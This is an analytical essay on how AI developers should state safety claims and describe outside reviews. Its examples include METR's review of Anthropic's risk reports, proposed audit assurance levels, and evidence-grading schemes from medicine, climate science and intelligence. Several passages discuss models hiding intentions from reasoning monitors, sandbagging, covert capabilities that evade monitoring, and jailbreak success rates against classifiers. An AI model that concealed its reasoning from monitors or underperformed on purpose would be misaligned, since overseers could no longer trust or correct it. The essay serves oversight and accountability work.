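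Anthropic gave METR a lot that the public did not see: the unredacted report, a critical review by one of the company's own teams, sample data from earlier tests, and answers to questions in writing and on calls. METR also had some evidence of its own, from measuring how well these models handle long software tasks, but it ran no new tests of the models or their safeguards for the review. It considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of bad behaviour by models, but decided, after consulting the company's researchers, that the examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect. It relied on Anthropic's evidence about the monitors' accuracy.

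METR's conclusion also depended on assumptions that only Anthropic could confirm, so METR sent the company a checklist. Its items included that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests, and that Anthropic had told METR everything essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic filled in the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

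Some of the other evidence also relied on Anthropic's word. The company estimated how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. This estimate was relevant to whether the new model might be dramatically more capable, but METR could not directly verify it. Anthropic also said it had received no whistleblower reports that it had broken its safety policy on sabotage risks.

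One of the checklist answers turned out to be doubtful. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and monitors can read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic at first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

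This case shows the value of outside review, because METR's question led to a correction that readers would not otherwise have had. But it also shows the weakness of a checklist. Anthropic seems to have given its first answer in good faith, and METR asked for further detail in only five areas, so an honest mistake elsewhere in the answers could have gone unnoticed.

A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to check METR's review before publication, and Anthropic made no changes to it. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, METR listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new. METR still thought, for example, that Anthropic was overconfident about detecting a model that hid its intentions without needing to reason about them in writing.

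Anthropic could fairly have told the public:

> METR read our unredacted report and agreed that the risk was low. It relied on our answers to a list of questions, which it could discuss with one employee, and it could not verify our estimates of computing power.

"METR verified that our models are safe" would have been false in almost every word.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale for stating how much a check took on trust. Accountants have a similar one with two grades, limited and reasonable assurance. The AI version has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

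| Level | Time and access | What the auditor assumes | What the auditor could then say |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Can query several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and sees some internal information | The company's statements are largely true | "In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks." |
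| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months. Sees some of the model's inner workings, logs and decision records, and interviews staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | "We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules for this model." |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | "We can see every major training run, and there are no undisclosed ones above the agreed size." |
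| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Adds tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has an entirely new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | "The company is keeping to the agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them." |

An assurance level describes how wrong the auditor could be, and in what way, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. At the two lower levels, an auditor may find mistakes and sloppiness but probably would not detect deliberate deception by the company.

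Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and name METR's 2025 review as one of the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might be possible during 2027 if investment began soon. By their very rough estimates, an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

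Several of the paper's authors have an interest in its conclusions. Brundage leads AVERI, an organisation set up to promote and develop this kind of auditing, which also endorsed the Illinois law. Others work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out assessments, or for UL Solutions, a product testing company. Three of them were at METR, whose review the paper holds up as an example. But the paper probably wasn't written to flatter these organisations, since it puts their best work at the lowest level of its scale. The scale is useful mainly because it makes auditors state their assumptions, which helps readers whatever its authors' motives.

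Some of the 2026 assessments are closer to AAL-2. Apollo Research is due to spend four months inside OpenAI with access to training data and unreleased models, which meets the paper's description of that level for time and for some of the access. But an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, which is harder if the company selects the interviewees. OpenAI would be unwise to claim AAL-2 until Apollo reports what it asked for and what it received.

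### Objections to outside checks

Auditors who depend on their clients may go easy on them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Rules elsewhere commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist AI auditor could hardly meet that standard, because even with six equally large clients, each would provide about 17% of its fees.

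*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) collects several proposed remedies. Companies could pay into a common fund, a regulator could keep a list of auditors and rotate them, and the law could give auditors a right to publish critical findings. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors' pay should never depend on the audit's result, but they doubt this is enough, since an auditor may still hope to be hired again.

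These remedies would not remove an evaluator's dependence on access. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. According to Reuters, they edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also admitted that, while drafting, they had considered the risk that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Although METR had no fee at stake, it and everyone else in the field could lose future invitations.

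A legal right of access would help more than a new way of paying for verification. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. The new state laws change this only in part. Illinois will require audits, but developers will still hire their own auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law, passed in September 2026, under which verification organisations must earn a state designation by 2028. These organisations will have to demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer will have to hire one.

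A shortage of experts is harder to fix through legislation. The Frontier Model Forum observes that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. The Hugging Face investigation had three researchers, who at first had two days at OpenAI and eventually six. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

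Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors subcontract specialists and that academics train to do audits part-time. Many people with the right skills own shares in AI companies, so the proposal bars lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit but lets others on the team take part if they disclose theirs. This seems reasonable while the field is small, provided the disclosure appears in the published report. An evaluator with too few people can also check a narrower claim. A three-week review of a few monitors found something for Anthropic to fix, but investigators who spent six days on a huge incident were unsure what they had missed.

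Companies also object that outsiders could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers. Other industries manage this risk. Financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies routinely read confidential records, and Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. They recommend that AI evaluators also work on site, under physical security controls, and keep editorial control, while the developer has only a narrow right to redact sensitive details.

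Independent verification is hard when the evidence is confidential. Anthropic's estimate of the computing power behind Opus 4 was commercially sensitive, but it mattered to the argument about risk. METR saw the estimate, agreed that Anthropic should withhold it, and told readers that it was material to the assessment. A sceptic would want more, but this is much better than leaving the omission unexplained.

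The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems far better. This is true, but the Forum also lets developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep they should go. The value of internal work doesn't require that, and the Forum's members are the companies that would be assessed. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, accepted that internal evaluation was more mature at the time but concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be sufficient, since people tend to be more forgiving of their own work.

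### Phrases and the facts they require

A company that describes an outside check honestly has to limit its claims to what the check covered. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, setting and uses that the evaluator examined, not to a whole family of models or the company's brand. For example, if outside assessors approve one of OpenAI's monitors, OpenAI can't use that approval to advertise "independently assessed AI".

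Each phrase below needs the name of the outside body, the version, the date and the facts in the right-hand column. A company that lacks one of those facts should choose a weaker phrase or disclose the exception.

| Phrase | Facts it requires |
|---|---|
| "Tested for us by X" | X ran the test, and the company directed or commissioned it. This is internal validation if the company controlled the work. |
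| "Tested by X" | X designed and ran its own test. The statement says who paid and which safeguards were switched on. |
| "Reviewed by X" | X read the company's evidence and argument and gave its own opinion. The statement says what X saw, what it took on trust and whether it agreed. |
| "Reproduced by X" | X ran the company's test again and got a similar result. The statement gives both results. |
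| "Audited by X" | X compared the company's practices with a named law, standard or policy. The statement gives the period, the parts of the company that X examined and the assurance level. |
| "Verified by X" | X checked one specific claim against evidence that it gathered or tested itself, found the claim to be true, and could have published the opposite finding without the company's approval. |
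| "Independent" (added to any of these) | The company did not choose the question, design the test, pay for it, restrict access or have power over publication. If it did any of these, the statement says which. |

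## Saying how strong the evidence is

An operator that words its claim carefully and names who checked it still has to tell readers how much to rely on the result. Many safety statements leave this unclear because they use one word, such as "risk" or "likely", to mean several things.

A school choosing between three companies' AI products would learn almost nothing from the statement "There is a low risk of a dangerous request getting past our filter," because all three could write it in good faith. One company has tested its filter thoroughly and found that 1% of dangerous requests get through. Another has a filter that lets through 30%, but the answers contain little that isn't in a school textbook. The third has barely tested its filter and hasn't seen a failure yet.

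A clearer statement would give the size of the effect or risk (how much harm a failure would do), its probability (how likely a failure is) and the confidence the evidence warrants. Confidence here means evidential weight, or how strongly the evidence supports a claim, regardless of how favourable the claim is. It is separate from probability. For example, you can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have no confidence in a stranger's tip that a horse has a 95% chance of winning.

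In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (roughly, models acting against their developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an argument for a rating of "very low", which is then raised to "low" because of increased uncertainty. Greater uncertainty can justify a higher rating. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is one in a thousand. The average is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate it considers most likely. But readers who see only the new rating can't tell how much of the change comes from more dangerous models and how much from Anthropic being less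 sure about them.

### Grading medical evidence with GRADE

Other fields have spent decades on this problem. Medical reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate their certainty that a treatment's true effect is close to the estimate. The grades are high, moderate, low and very low. Each outcome gets its own grade, so a drug can have high-certainty evidence on pain relief and very low-certainty evidence on a rare side effect.

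Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then take off one or two levels for each serious problem of five kinds:

- bias in how researchers ran the studies
- results that differ between studies without explanation
- indirectness, meaning evidence about different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question
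- imprecision, such as a wide confidence interval
- signs that researchers left unfavourable studies unpublished

Reviewers can raise the grade of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the known biases would have hidden the effect.

A company could rate its evidence in the same way for the filter in the running example. Suppose that evidence from a controlled test starts at high. For a claim about plain English requests for chemical weapons, the rating might drop one level for bias, to moderate, because the company's own staff wrote the prompts and decided what counted as a block. For the advertised claim about all "dangerous requests", which uses the same 99% figure, the rating would drop two more levels for indirectness, to very low, because the test covered only one subject.

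GRADE also matches verbs to levels of certainty, which may be the easiest part to borrow. Santesso and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, suggest writing that a treatment "reduces" a problem when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, they suggest calling the evidence "very uncertain". An honest advertisement for the filter could therefore use no wording stronger than "may block".

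GRADE's starting grades don't carry over as well to AI safety. A randomised trial earns its high grade because random allocation makes the groups comparable, and AI safety has no equally trusted kind of test. Attackers, unlike diseases, can also read about a defence and look for a way round it. With Anthropic's first classifiers, jailbreaks succeeded about a twentieth as often as without them, a risk ratio of about 0.05. Under GRADE, a risk ratio below 0.2 is a very large effect, which can raise observational evidence by two levels because bias alone seldom produces a difference that big. But a very large effect against last month's attacks is much weaker evidence of how well a filter will stop next month's.

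### Likelihood and confidence in climate science and intelligence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has separate terms for confidence in a finding and for the probability of an event, which GRADE doesn't express. Under guidance that Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote in 2010, each team of authors rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. Together these ratings determine one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. If the team can also quantify the uncertainty, it adds a likelihood term with a fixed range of probabilities.

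American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), last substantially revised in 2015. The need for it was clear decades earlier. In 1951 an official estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office responsible, later asked his colleagues, all of whom had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

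The two standards give different meanings to the same words:

| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

Anthropic used a third definition in its February survey of 16 employees, where "unlikely" meant anything below 50%. An AI company that uses these words has to say which table it is using or print the range next to the word.

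ICD 203 also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst would have to split "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" into two sentences and explain in the second where the confidence comes from. A statement about the filter might read, "The filter will almost certainly (95–99%) block a plain English request for help with chemical weapons. We have moderate confidence in this, because we wrote the test ourselves and ran it once." The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, distinguish information from assumptions, and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. These requirements would all suit a risk report.

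Like AI companies, intelligence analysts often write about evidence they can't show. But a school that buys a chatbot can't demand to see the company's evidence the way a president can demand to see an analyst's sources. Unlike analysts, AI companies also sell what they assess.

The IPCC's use of agreement is harder to apply within a single company. Agreement strengthens a finding when research groups in many countries reach the same result by different methods. When 16 colleagues at one company agree, they may all rely on the same data and have the same reasons to hope for a particular answer.

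Neither vocabulary was designed for rare catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest term covers 0% to 1%, and ICD 203's covers 1% to 5%. A 1% chance of a disaster might be a good reason to stop a project, and a one-in-a-million chance might not be, but the IPCC would call both "exceptionally unlikely". For such risks, an operator should give at least an order of magnitude, or admit that it can't.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

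Accountants have standard terms for how much work supports a conclusion. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects such as companies' emissions, a practitioner can give reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. Limited assurance requires much less work, often mainly questioning management and checking that the figures make sense together.

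Accountants word their conclusions differently for each level of assurance. After checking the filter's 99%, an accountant giving reasonable assurance would write something like "In our opinion, the figure is fairly stated in all material respects." One giving limited assurance would write "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the figure is materially misstated." AI companies could use this distinction now. "We found no evidence of sandbagging" is worded like a limited-assurance conclusion. The labels are less helpful to ordinary readers, who may not realise that "reasonable" means a high level of assurance.

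An operator can't give itself either grade of assurance, because assurance comes from someone outside. The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues build on the same idea. ISAE 3000 also requires the practitioner to measure the subject against suitable criteria. A false alarm rate with a published scoring rule could meet this requirement, but a claim that a model is "safe" almost certainly couldn't.

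Materiality is a bigger difference. An accountant can overlook a small error in a large total because it wouldn't change an investor's decision, but a filter that misses one request in 2,000 might miss the only one that mattered.

### Finding the weakest premise

A single grade also doesn't show which part of an argument deserves the most doubt. A safety case can show this by breaking its conclusion into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence a reader can examine.

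For the filter, the conclusion might be that the company can offer its chat app without giving anyone material help with chemical weapons. The argument might need four premises:

1. The filter catches nearly all such requests, including disguised ones.
2. All of the app's traffic goes through the filter.
3. The answers that get through don't add up to a usable recipe.
4. The company would discover a new jailbreak and fix it before anyone did serious harm.

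Suppose the company puts the first three at 95% each and the last at 60%. The chance that all four are true can't be higher than 60%, however good the rest of the evidence is. If the premises are independent, it is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.60 \approx 0.51$$

Improving the filter until the first premise reaches 99% would raise confidence in the conclusion to only about 54%, while improving jailbreak detection enough to bring the last premise to 80% would raise it to 69%. Even so, the company's marketing would probably focus on the filter's block rate.

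The calculation applies when the argument needs every premise. If two safeguards each suffice on their own, the argument fails only when both fail, but the company has to show that the same attack wouldn't defeat both. Even a premise that looks trivial can be false. The second premise failed when Anthropic's biological weapons filters weren't running on contractors' traffic.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report, sets out its argument about misalignment in much this way, in eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, which would include reasoning or acting harmfully without leaving signs that monitors could detect. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes. As Mowshowitz points out, the company also acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1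 were false. This helps critics by showing them where to focus. But under the definitions above, "unlikely" could mean a chance of 10%, 40% or 49%, a wide range for a claim that many others depend on.

Claim 3 has a related problem. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that the models have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Of its four supporting arguments, it says two make this "unlikely" and two make it only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can together justify a strong conclusion, but only to the extent that they could fail independently. If models were good at hiding their intentions, that would undermine Anthropic's assessment of their alignment, and perhaps also the reassuring record of earlier models.

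In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. In its November statement on managing frontier risk, OpenAI presented safety cases as part of its process. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, safety cases require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases.

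The outside assessments that began that month are supposed to complement these safety cases. Mowshowitz lists four claims that Apollo Research will examine: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The last claim probably matters most, because if it is false, finding no subversion in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence that there was none.

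A safety case can also be long and expensive yet only confirm what its authors already believe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had completed a safety case for the aircraft type not long before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. About 40% of the hazards they identified were still open when the contractor handed over its work. OpenAI's commitment is therefore worth much more if its staff or outside assessors are rewarded for finding the weak premise, and if the public eventually learns what it was.

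### Anthropic and the factor of two

In August 2026 Anthropic had to describe a number that was extremely close to one of its own safety thresholds. The threshold is for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and it comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. SiliconANGLE quotes the definition as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", or two years of progress in one. By that point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. If Anthropic wrongly believes that it hasn't reached the threshold, those protections could be in place too late.

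In the public version of the August report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...", and added that it was less confident about this than before. It also wrote a private version, which METR read for its outside review. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

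In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered, those of 15 July, was low. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

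METR was right about the wording. Even if the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of only 0.1, which would be remarkably precise for such a quantity, there would be about a 38% chance that the true figure exceeded 2. With a standard error of 0.3, the chance would be 46%. Both percentages assume that errors were equally likely in either direction. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which would lower these chances, but not enough to justify a flat "not yet".

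In Anthropic's defence, its best guess was below 2, the policy calls for a yes-or-no answer, and Anthropic acknowledged in the public report that it was less confident. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably imagine a speed-up of 1.3. Anthropic could have written, "We estimate the speed-up at just under 2, and it may already be higher." Confidentiality probably wasn't the reason it didn't, since Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review and these details still appeared in November.

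METR had objected that the evidence in the February report was weak. This time, the problem was that Anthropic sounded more certain in public than in private about whether it had crossed a line.

On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. As quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the evaluators.

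In one study, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. An operator that published only "1.9 (1.5 to 2.8)" would therefore overstate its confidence, even though it reported the margin of error correctly.

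"About twice as fast" does not prove that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because the two figures measure different things. METR judged, very roughly, that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. But METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when AI was already helping with research to some extent, and a comparison with the time before that help would give a larger figure. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee, mentions sceptics who thought the study lacked rigour, largely because of the redactions, and asks how much a result on well-specified tasks shows when people still specify those tasks.

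Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026): "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." This is better than the sentence in the public risk report because he is firm about the direction of the effect and unsure about its size, which matches the evidence.

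A few days before METR published, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Soon after, in an amended filing on 10 November, it announced that it had met it. The policy applies whether a company observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic explained that it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

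Someone who read only the headlines would have seen "not yet" in August and "met" in November, and might have concluded that Anthropic had measured a doubling in between, though it had not announced one. Acting on a forecast is the more cautious policy, because the protections should be in place before the speed-up arrives. The November statement is defensible as written because it gives its basis, but it does not answer METR's question of whether the July models had already crossed the threshold.

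### Whether hedging makes a statement useless

Companies might object that customers will ignore a statement full of qualifications or stop trusting the company, and that journalists will write about a more confident competitor. Researchers have tested parts of this objection on readers.

Words alone convey probability poorly. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes a study in which 223 people read sentences from IPCC reports and said what probabilities they conveyed. The readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages. In both studies, readers came closer to the intended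 meaning when a numerical range appeared beside the words.

Readers are more likely to interpret a probability term as intended when its numeric range appears beside it. For *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the terms in ICD 203. Participants' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average without any guide, and 66% of the time when the range followed each term in brackets. Letting people click through to a table or hover over the word to see the range was not substantially better than giving no guide. A company that defines "unlikely" in an appendix should therefore assume that hardly anyone will use the definition.

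Stating uncertainty reduces trust, but not by much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming. Some saw it on its own, others with a numerical range, and others with a verbal warning that it might be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, mostly after the verbal warning.

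These were the kind of facts that official bodies publish, and readers may be less forgiving of a company describing its own product. Trust is also not quite the right measure. If the only evidence for a filter's 99% figure is one test by its maker, readers are better off knowing this and trusting the figure a little less.

Caution doesn't seem to reduce news coverage either. In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues worked with nine press offices and randomly assigned 312 press releases on health research to four groups. They left one group alone. In the others, they suggested headlines and claims that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit caveat about cause and effect, or both. They analysed 2,257 news stories. Of the releases assigned a caveat, 53% received coverage, compared with 56% of the rest. The figure was 55% both for releases assigned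 matched headlines and claims and for those that weren't.

The trial was weakened because press officers often added caution to releases in the other groups and didn't always accept the suggested changes. The researchers therefore also compared releases by their final content, though this comparison was not randomised. When a release included a caveat, about 20% of the resulting stories repeated it. Headlines followed releases more closely, with 60% matching the evidence when the release did and 32% when it didn't.

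This is a reason for an operator to put the qualification inside the claim, as in the shorter rewrite of the filter's advertisement. If the company keeps the original wording and adds a paragraph of limitations, the public will probably see only the 99%. The objection fully applies to a general disclaimer such as "no system is perfect", because that is equally true of a filter that fails once a year and one that fails every hour.

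## How medicine, transport and product certification handle safety claims

An AI company that publishes only its best test result usually breaks no rule written for AI. In older industries, rules limit what drug makers, carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and sellers of encryption software may say about their products. Some of these rules exist because companies' own accounts had misled people.

### Medicines and the trials nobody published

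In the United States, a company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Since 1962 the law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, meaning evidence from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. Under the FDA's regulations, such a study has a written plan, a control group and a reliable measure of whether patients improved, and it assigns patients to groups in a way that limits bias. It also needs precautions against wishful thinking, so researchers usually don't tell patients or doctors who is getting the drug.

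The test behind the 99% filter claim in the running example would not meet most of these standards. It had no control, and the company's own staff wrote the prompts and judged the results. The company could fix much of this with little effort by sending the same prompts to the previous filter and not telling the graders which filter produced each answer.

The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two such studies, because one can succeed by luck. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in a single trial, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two trials out of two. But suppose the company runs ten trials and shows people only the best two. The chance that at least two of the ten succeed is

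$$1-0.975^{10}-10\times 0.025\times 0.975^{9}\approx 0.025$$

which is 1 in 40 again. The second trial protects patients only if somebody knows about the other eight.

Trial registration solves this by making researchers announce a trial before they have a result. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its researchers registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The registry entry states the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, the one measurement that will decide whether the trial succeeded. A 2007 US law also requires most drug trials to be registered and their results to be posted, generally within a year of completion.

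*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) provides the best evidence of what happens without public registration. Companies had to give the FDA their plans for each trial in advance, so the agency's files on 12 antidepressants contained a nearly complete list: 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Turner and colleagues looked for each trial in the medical journals.

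| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have found that 94% were positive (48 of 51), compared with 51% in the FDA's files (38 of 74). The 22 unpublished trials explain part of the gap, but the 11 that were unfavourable in the FDA's files and favourable in the journals are more disturbing. An article could make a trial look favourable by, for example, emphasising a result that hadn't been its primary outcome.

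The drugs' average effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, and the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs. All 12 drugs still beat a placebo in the FDA's data, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held trials back or journals had rejected them, but the distinction matters little to patients because the published record is misleading either way.

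Registration seems to help. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became the norm for these studies, 17 found a benefit. Only 2 of the 25 published later did. Other things changed over the same decades, including the treatments given to control groups, so registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Compliance with reporting rules has also been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that only 41% of 4,209 trials required to report results under American law had done so on time.

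American drug law also controls what a company says after approval. The FDA approves a label, a document that states the drug's uses, doses and risks, and the company's promotion must be consistent with it. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company generally may not promote them. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion to settle a group of cases, one of which concerned its promotion of the antidepressant Paxil for patients under 18, a use the FDA had never approved.

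The first expectation for AI is that operators register their tests. Before testing a filter, a company would publish the version, the number and kind of prompts, the scoring rule and the score that would count as a failure. Afterwards it would publish a result for every registered test, including any it abandoned. Registration would have answered the complaint that nobody outside Anthropic knew which score on its biological risk tests would have crossed the threshold. If the plan itself would help attackers, the company can keep it secret and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. An auditor could later use the hash to confirm that the plan came before the result.

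The other expectation is that advertising stays within what the system card says, as drug advertising stays within the label. When Anthropic claims "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", it would then also have to say, as the system card does, that the classifiers may not be perfectly robust. The comparison is generous to AI companies, because they write their own system cards, while the FDA can refuse a drug label.

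Years of trials make sense for a drug because it stays the same substance for decades. AI developers release new versions every few months, so spending years testing each one would be pointless. This is a stronger argument against FDA-style approval than against registration, because a company can file a plan in an afternoon and reuse it for the next version.

Adversarial testing is harder to plan in advance because a good tester drops an attack that isn't working and tries something else, so nobody can list all the prompts beforehand. The operator can still register the number of testers, their hours, what counts as a break and when the exercise stops. Medicine also has no solution for very rare harms. Drug trials routinely miss side effects that affect one patient in 50,000, so regulators rely on reports after the drug goes on sale, which works when the harm comes to one patient at a time.

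### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes a regularly updated comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
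| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

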